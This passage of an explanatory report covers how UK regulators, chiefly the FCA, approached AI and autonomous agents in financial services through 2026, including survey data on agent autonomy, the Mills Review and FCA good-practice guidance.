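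### AI agents

The 2026 survey was the first of the four to report on agents in detail. It distinguished four levels of autonomy, and firms could report more than one. The loan examples here are only illustrations:

| Level | A lender's agent might... | Share of firms | Number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | collect an applicant's records and recommend a decision to an employee | 80% | 84 |
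| Action within predefined rules | request missing documents whenever a form is incomplete | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | process applications, but need approval for unusual ones | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | approve loans and pay them out with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% therefore represents about two of the 105 firms, and one more would have made it 3%. Even if the firms had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%. The survey was voluntary, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is fair to conclude that broad autonomy was rare among these firms in mid-2026, but a later rise to 4% would not show that the true rate had doubled.

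The 80% figure covers only the 105 respondents that completed the full survey. The 84 firms with agents make up 43% of all 196 respondents. The true share among the 196 could be much higher, because many of the other 91 probably have agents too. At least 64 of those 91 were using AI of some kind.

The new figure is 2% of firms, whereas the 2024 survey's 2% for "fully autonomous decision-making" was a share of AI uses, so the two are not directly comparable. A bank with 200 systems and one highly autonomous agent would barely affect the 2024 figure but would count fully in the new one.

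Most agents did fairly routine work, and productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, rising to 34% when deployments planned for the coming year are included. No more than 9% had deployed agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

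"Decision support" may involve less human control than it appears. The authorities had warned in DP5/22 about reviewers who simply accept a system's recommendations. If an employee at the lender approves 300 of an agent's recommendations a day and never rejects one, the firm can truthfully report that a human makes the decisions. The survey does not report how often people overrule their agents, which would measure autonomy better than the label does.

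A count of firms also doesn't show how agents affect each other. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far. The committee is concerned that many agents could respond to the same information at once and move deposits or investments faster than firms and regulators can react, even if each agent does exactly what its owner intended. Some of those agents may belong to customers or technology companies, and a survey of financial firms would not count them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published that month, sets out its expectations for agents and addresses technology providers as well as financial firms.

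## What the FCA concluded, and how Rathi has put it

The FCA has decided not to write AI-specific rules because it considers that the Consumer Duty, the SM&CR and its requirements on firms' systems and controls already apply. It has held this position since its AI Update of April 2024, through criticism from MPs and a long review by one of its own executives. Since then, it has also given firms more help applying the existing rules.

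### From the AI Update to 2026

In 2023 the government asked regulators to apply five principles to AI in their sectors. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. In the AI Update, the FCA matched each principle to its existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty for fairness and the SM&CR for accountability. The match was weakest on explainability, where the FCA acknowledged that its framework did not specifically address how transparent or explainable an AI system must be, and pointed to more general duties towards consumers.

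The FCA explained again in 2025 why it was avoiding extra regulation, before opening a "supercharged sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI on Nvidia's computing equipment. As Financial Planning Today reported, the FCA argued that its framework "mitigates many of the risks associated with AI". It also thought that, with the technology moving so fast, this approach was the best way to support growth and competitiveness. It reserved the right to update the rules if necessary.

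The first reason is a claim about what existing rules cover, and finding a serious harm that no rule covers would disprove it only if it said "all" instead of "many". The second is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept for the sake of growth, which evidence about model risk can't settle on its own. The FCA has had a secondary duty to support growth since 2023.

The position had not changed by mid-2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray summarised it for clients as supervision without an AI rulebook, and advised them to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice.

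### What Rathi has said

Rathi spoke about AI at the Financial Times' Global Banking Summit in December 2025. The law firm BCLP, in *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), read his remarks and the FCA's evidence to Parliament as an attempt to promote innovation while protecting consumers and financial stability.

Rathi spoke about AI several times in 2026. On 24 June he discussed AI and the pace of law, and on 22 October he discussed how AI could magnify risks in markets. His speech of 30 November, *Financial capability in a digital age* (2026), was for an event about people's ability to manage their money.

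The subject of the October speech is closer to the concerns of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, on which Rathi sits, than to the earlier debate about whether firms need new rules. This could reflect a shift in emphasis towards risk, but three speeches are limited evidence, and a chief executive chooses subjects to suit the audience. The FCA maintained its decision against AI-specific rules throughout.

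Officials other than Rathi have made some of the FCA's more striking statements about AI. For instance, Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said in a speech that the FCA is becoming an "agentic regulator", one that uses AI agents itself.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It thought this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

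The MPs wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers have to do to satisfy the regulator that they have AI under control. They also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks. They wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under the UK's regime for critical third parties, which gives the financial regulators powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

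The committee disagreed with the FCA less than the criticism makes it sound, because it mainly asked for guidance on existing rules, which the FCA could give without an AI rulebook. After the MPs reported, the FCA promised further guidance, according to a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham added that firms liked the FCA's position but struggled to work out what the rules meant in new and untested situations.

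The MPs had a good point about speed. Respondents to DP5/22 had asked for much the same guidance by February 2023, more than three and a half years before the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA had meanwhile started working with individual firms. In AI Live Testing, selected firms try out AI systems in real-world conditions with support and oversight from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. The scheme is for firms that are ready to use a system in live markets, while the sandbox suits firms at an earlier stage. The FCA says the uses firms are exploring include debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling and helping customers make better spending decisions.

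The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and started working with the first group that October. A second group was due to start testing in April 2026. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), each group would have about five to ten firms, possibly more. The process would take about 12 months, and the FCA promised an evaluation report at the end.

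The feedback on the proposal is useful because it shows where firms and their advisers have difficulty. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. The FCA stressed that the summary of responses did not set out the FCA's own views.

Respondents found it hard to decide when a model is good enough to launch. They asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or a firm should require 95%, and whether a model must beat the people who currently do the job or only match them.

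The lender from the earlier sections shows why a single threshold would be a poor answer. If 5% of its borrowers default, a model that predicts nobody will default is right 95% of the time, so it passes the stricter test despite being useless. The lender would have to look separately at how many defaulters the model misses and how many good borrowers it rejects, then decide how to trade off the two errors.

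Some respondents were worried about rare but serious failures, which are difficult to test for. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer dangerous debt advice once in every 1,000 conversations. A firm that tests it on 1,000 independent conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. It needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 100,000 conversations a year, the chatbot would give dangerous advice about 100 times. Testing in live conditions can help because real customers ask questions that the firm's testers would not think of. But a small pilot may miss such a failure, so monitoring has to continue after launch.

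Some respondents suggested that consistently good results might provide enough assurance even if nobody can explain step by step how a model works. This fits the Consumer Duty, which is mostly about outcomes. The approach seems reasonable for a system that sorts complaints into categories, but is less satisfactory for a rejected borrower, who gets little comfort from the model's average performance. Respondents also pointed out that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, which makes it hard for firms using their models to explain decisions.

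A few respondents blamed the SM&CR for delays. They argued that senior managers don't know what counts as "reasonable steps" and hold back from using AI for fear of personal consequences. One firm added that people expect an AI system to be nearly perfect, even where it already does better than a human.

The FCA can learn a lot about particular systems from AI Live Testing, which has perhaps 10 to 20 firms in its first two groups. It can learn little about typical firms this way, because the participants applied to work closely with their regulator and the FCA selected them.

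### The Mills Review

The FCA's board also asked Sheldon Mills, the executive director who had co-chaired the first meeting of the AIPPF, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries. The FCA's page for *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) gives the publication date as 6 July 2026.

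Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, concluded that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted clarity about the existing system rather than changes to it, and no firm argued for changing how the SM&CR holds senior managers accountable. Most respondents gave the same answer in 2023. This agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because firms have an interest in avoiding new duties and Mills was reviewing a framework he had helped to build, as he acknowledged in the case of the Consumer Duty.

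His conclusion came with a large qualification about autonomy. He described five roles that a person can have as AI takes over more of the work. The examples here are only illustrations:

| Person's role | What the AI does | A saver's AI might... |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | serves as a tool | explain how a fixed-rate account works |
| Collaborator | plans and acts together with the person | work out a monthly budget with the saver |
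| Consultant | compares options and recommends one | suggest an account, which the saver then opens |
| Approver | prepares actions for the person to authorise | fill in the application and wait for approval |
| Observer | acts continuously within agreed limits | move up to £5,000 a month to whichever account pays most |

Mills expected few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and thought "full autonomy seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". Responsibility becomes harder to trace towards the bottom of the table. If the saver's agent moves money into an account with a penalty for early withdrawal, the fault could lie with the agent's provider, the company that trained the underlying model, the bank that described the account badly, or the saver who set the limits. The SM&CR would help only with the regulated firms among them.

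The law firm Freshfields (2026) noted this tension. In its reading, Mills expected AI acting on behalf of firms and consumers to put increasing pressure on the SM&CR, the Consumer Duty and several other regimes, and recommended adapting them in a "disciplined and progressive" way. One of his seven recommendations is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory framework. So "sound" describes the current framework and does not rule out later changes.

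#### Risks that no single firm can see

Mills thought the most important thing for the FCA to watch was the system as a whole. He noted that about £300 billion sits in low-interest savings accounts. If agents moved a tenth of it to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would gain £600 million a year. But £30 billion would leave the banks that now hold it, and if many agents ran on the same model, much of it could leave at about the same time. This could happen even if every transfer were good for the customer and every firm complied with the Consumer Duty.

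He therefore recommended an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would support its human supervisors with AI tools that look for patterns across firms. He also wanted closer coordination with other authorities and better oversight of shared models and infrastructure.

Competition was another concern. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the fixed costs of investing in AI may favour large established firms. Mills also saw a risk that whoever controls the AI assistant would influence which products customers see.

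#### Which activities the FCA regulates

The first recommendation was to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that don't. The boundary depends on what a company does, so a general-purpose chatbot may influence someone's choice of pension without its developer carrying on a regulated activity.

Mills reported that around 26% of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realised they would have no formal route to redress. A customer who gets bad advice from a regulated adviser can normally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but may have no comparable way to complain if the advice came from a chatbot.

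In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. Scottish Legal News reported in *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* that the FCA was considering whether general-purpose AI tools should come under its oversight.

The regulatory perimeter could matter more than whether the FCA writes AI-specific rules. If the perimeter were widened to include AI companies, existing rules would apply to them, and the FCA could still keep its promise not to write new ones for AI. The FCA could not widen the perimeter alone, because the Treasury and Parliament largely define regulated activities in legislation.

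The recommendations are Mills's own, and he left the decisions to the FCA's board and executives. But in October Rusu confirmed that the FCA was building the recommendations into its current work, according to Latham's account of Rusu's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026).

### Good and poor practice

The FCA published its main answer to the Treasury Committee on 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the MPs' deadline. In May it had reopened its "AI Input Zone", an online consultation, to ask what good practice looked like. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision, industry contacts, and schemes including AI Live Testing. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep important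 services running when something breaks.

The FCA's guidance warned, among other things, about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). A week later, the joint survey showed that suppliers provided more than half of firms' high-materiality systems.

A narrower FCA exercise gives a more concrete idea of the controls involved. In September 2026 the FCA reported on how firms were using the most advanced AI models in cyber security, as summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Some examples carry over easily to the lender:

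- **Governance:** firms limited what models were permitted to do, controlled their access to sensitive data and systems, and required human approval for riskier actions. The lender could let an agent read loan applications but not change a customer's bank details, and make it ask an employee before paying out a loan.
- **Testing:** some firms started with a few targeted uses to find out whether the organisation was ready. The lender could try its agent on missing documents before letting it near credit decisions.
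- **Oversight:** risk committees and senior leaders may need a clearer view of how AI affects the firm's known weaknesses and its dependence on suppliers.

These controls limit the damage a model can do even if nobody can explain it. In 2022, the forum's members had similarly proposed explaining the safeguards around an opaque model. But limits on access would not reveal that a credit model treats self-employed applicants unfairly. To detect that, the lender has to compare outcomes between groups.

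Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that the October paper shed little light on what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Examples do leave the regulator's expectations unclear. The head of lending can learn from another firm's mistake but still may not know whether "reasonable steps" means testing a model every quarter or every month. A fixed rule would settle that, but the right frequency for a stable credit model is probably wrong for one that changes weekly.

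Other lawyers expected enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported warnings that the FCA had found failings at more than 200 financial companies. This can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many companies the FCA looked at and how serious the failings were. Latham also expected closer scrutiny and advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples.

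In November, the FCA launched a platform with real-world examples of AI adoption, which it presented as a way for firms to identify trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). Five days later, it set out its expectations for AI agents, which also cover social media platforms. They include communicating transparently with customers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026). The FCA has much less power to enforce such expectations against companies outside its perimeter.

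### How the Bank and the PRA compare

The Bank and the PRA have also relied on existing frameworks. In April 2026 they wrote to ministers about their work on AI, and they have held roundtables with firms on model risk. The AI Consortium, which brings the authorities together with outside experts, now continues the public-private dialogue that the forum began.

The main practical difference is still SS1/23, which the PRA applies only to some of the banks and investment firms it supervises. A consumer lender regulated only by the FCA now has the October paper, which covers some of the same topics but doesn't set up an equivalent process.

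The two authorities have different jobs and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, different legal tools and audiences. These differences do not fully explain the gap, because the FCA is responsible for the financial soundness of the firms that it alone regulates, as well as their treatment of customers. It could publish model risk principles for those firms without writing a rule specifically about AI.
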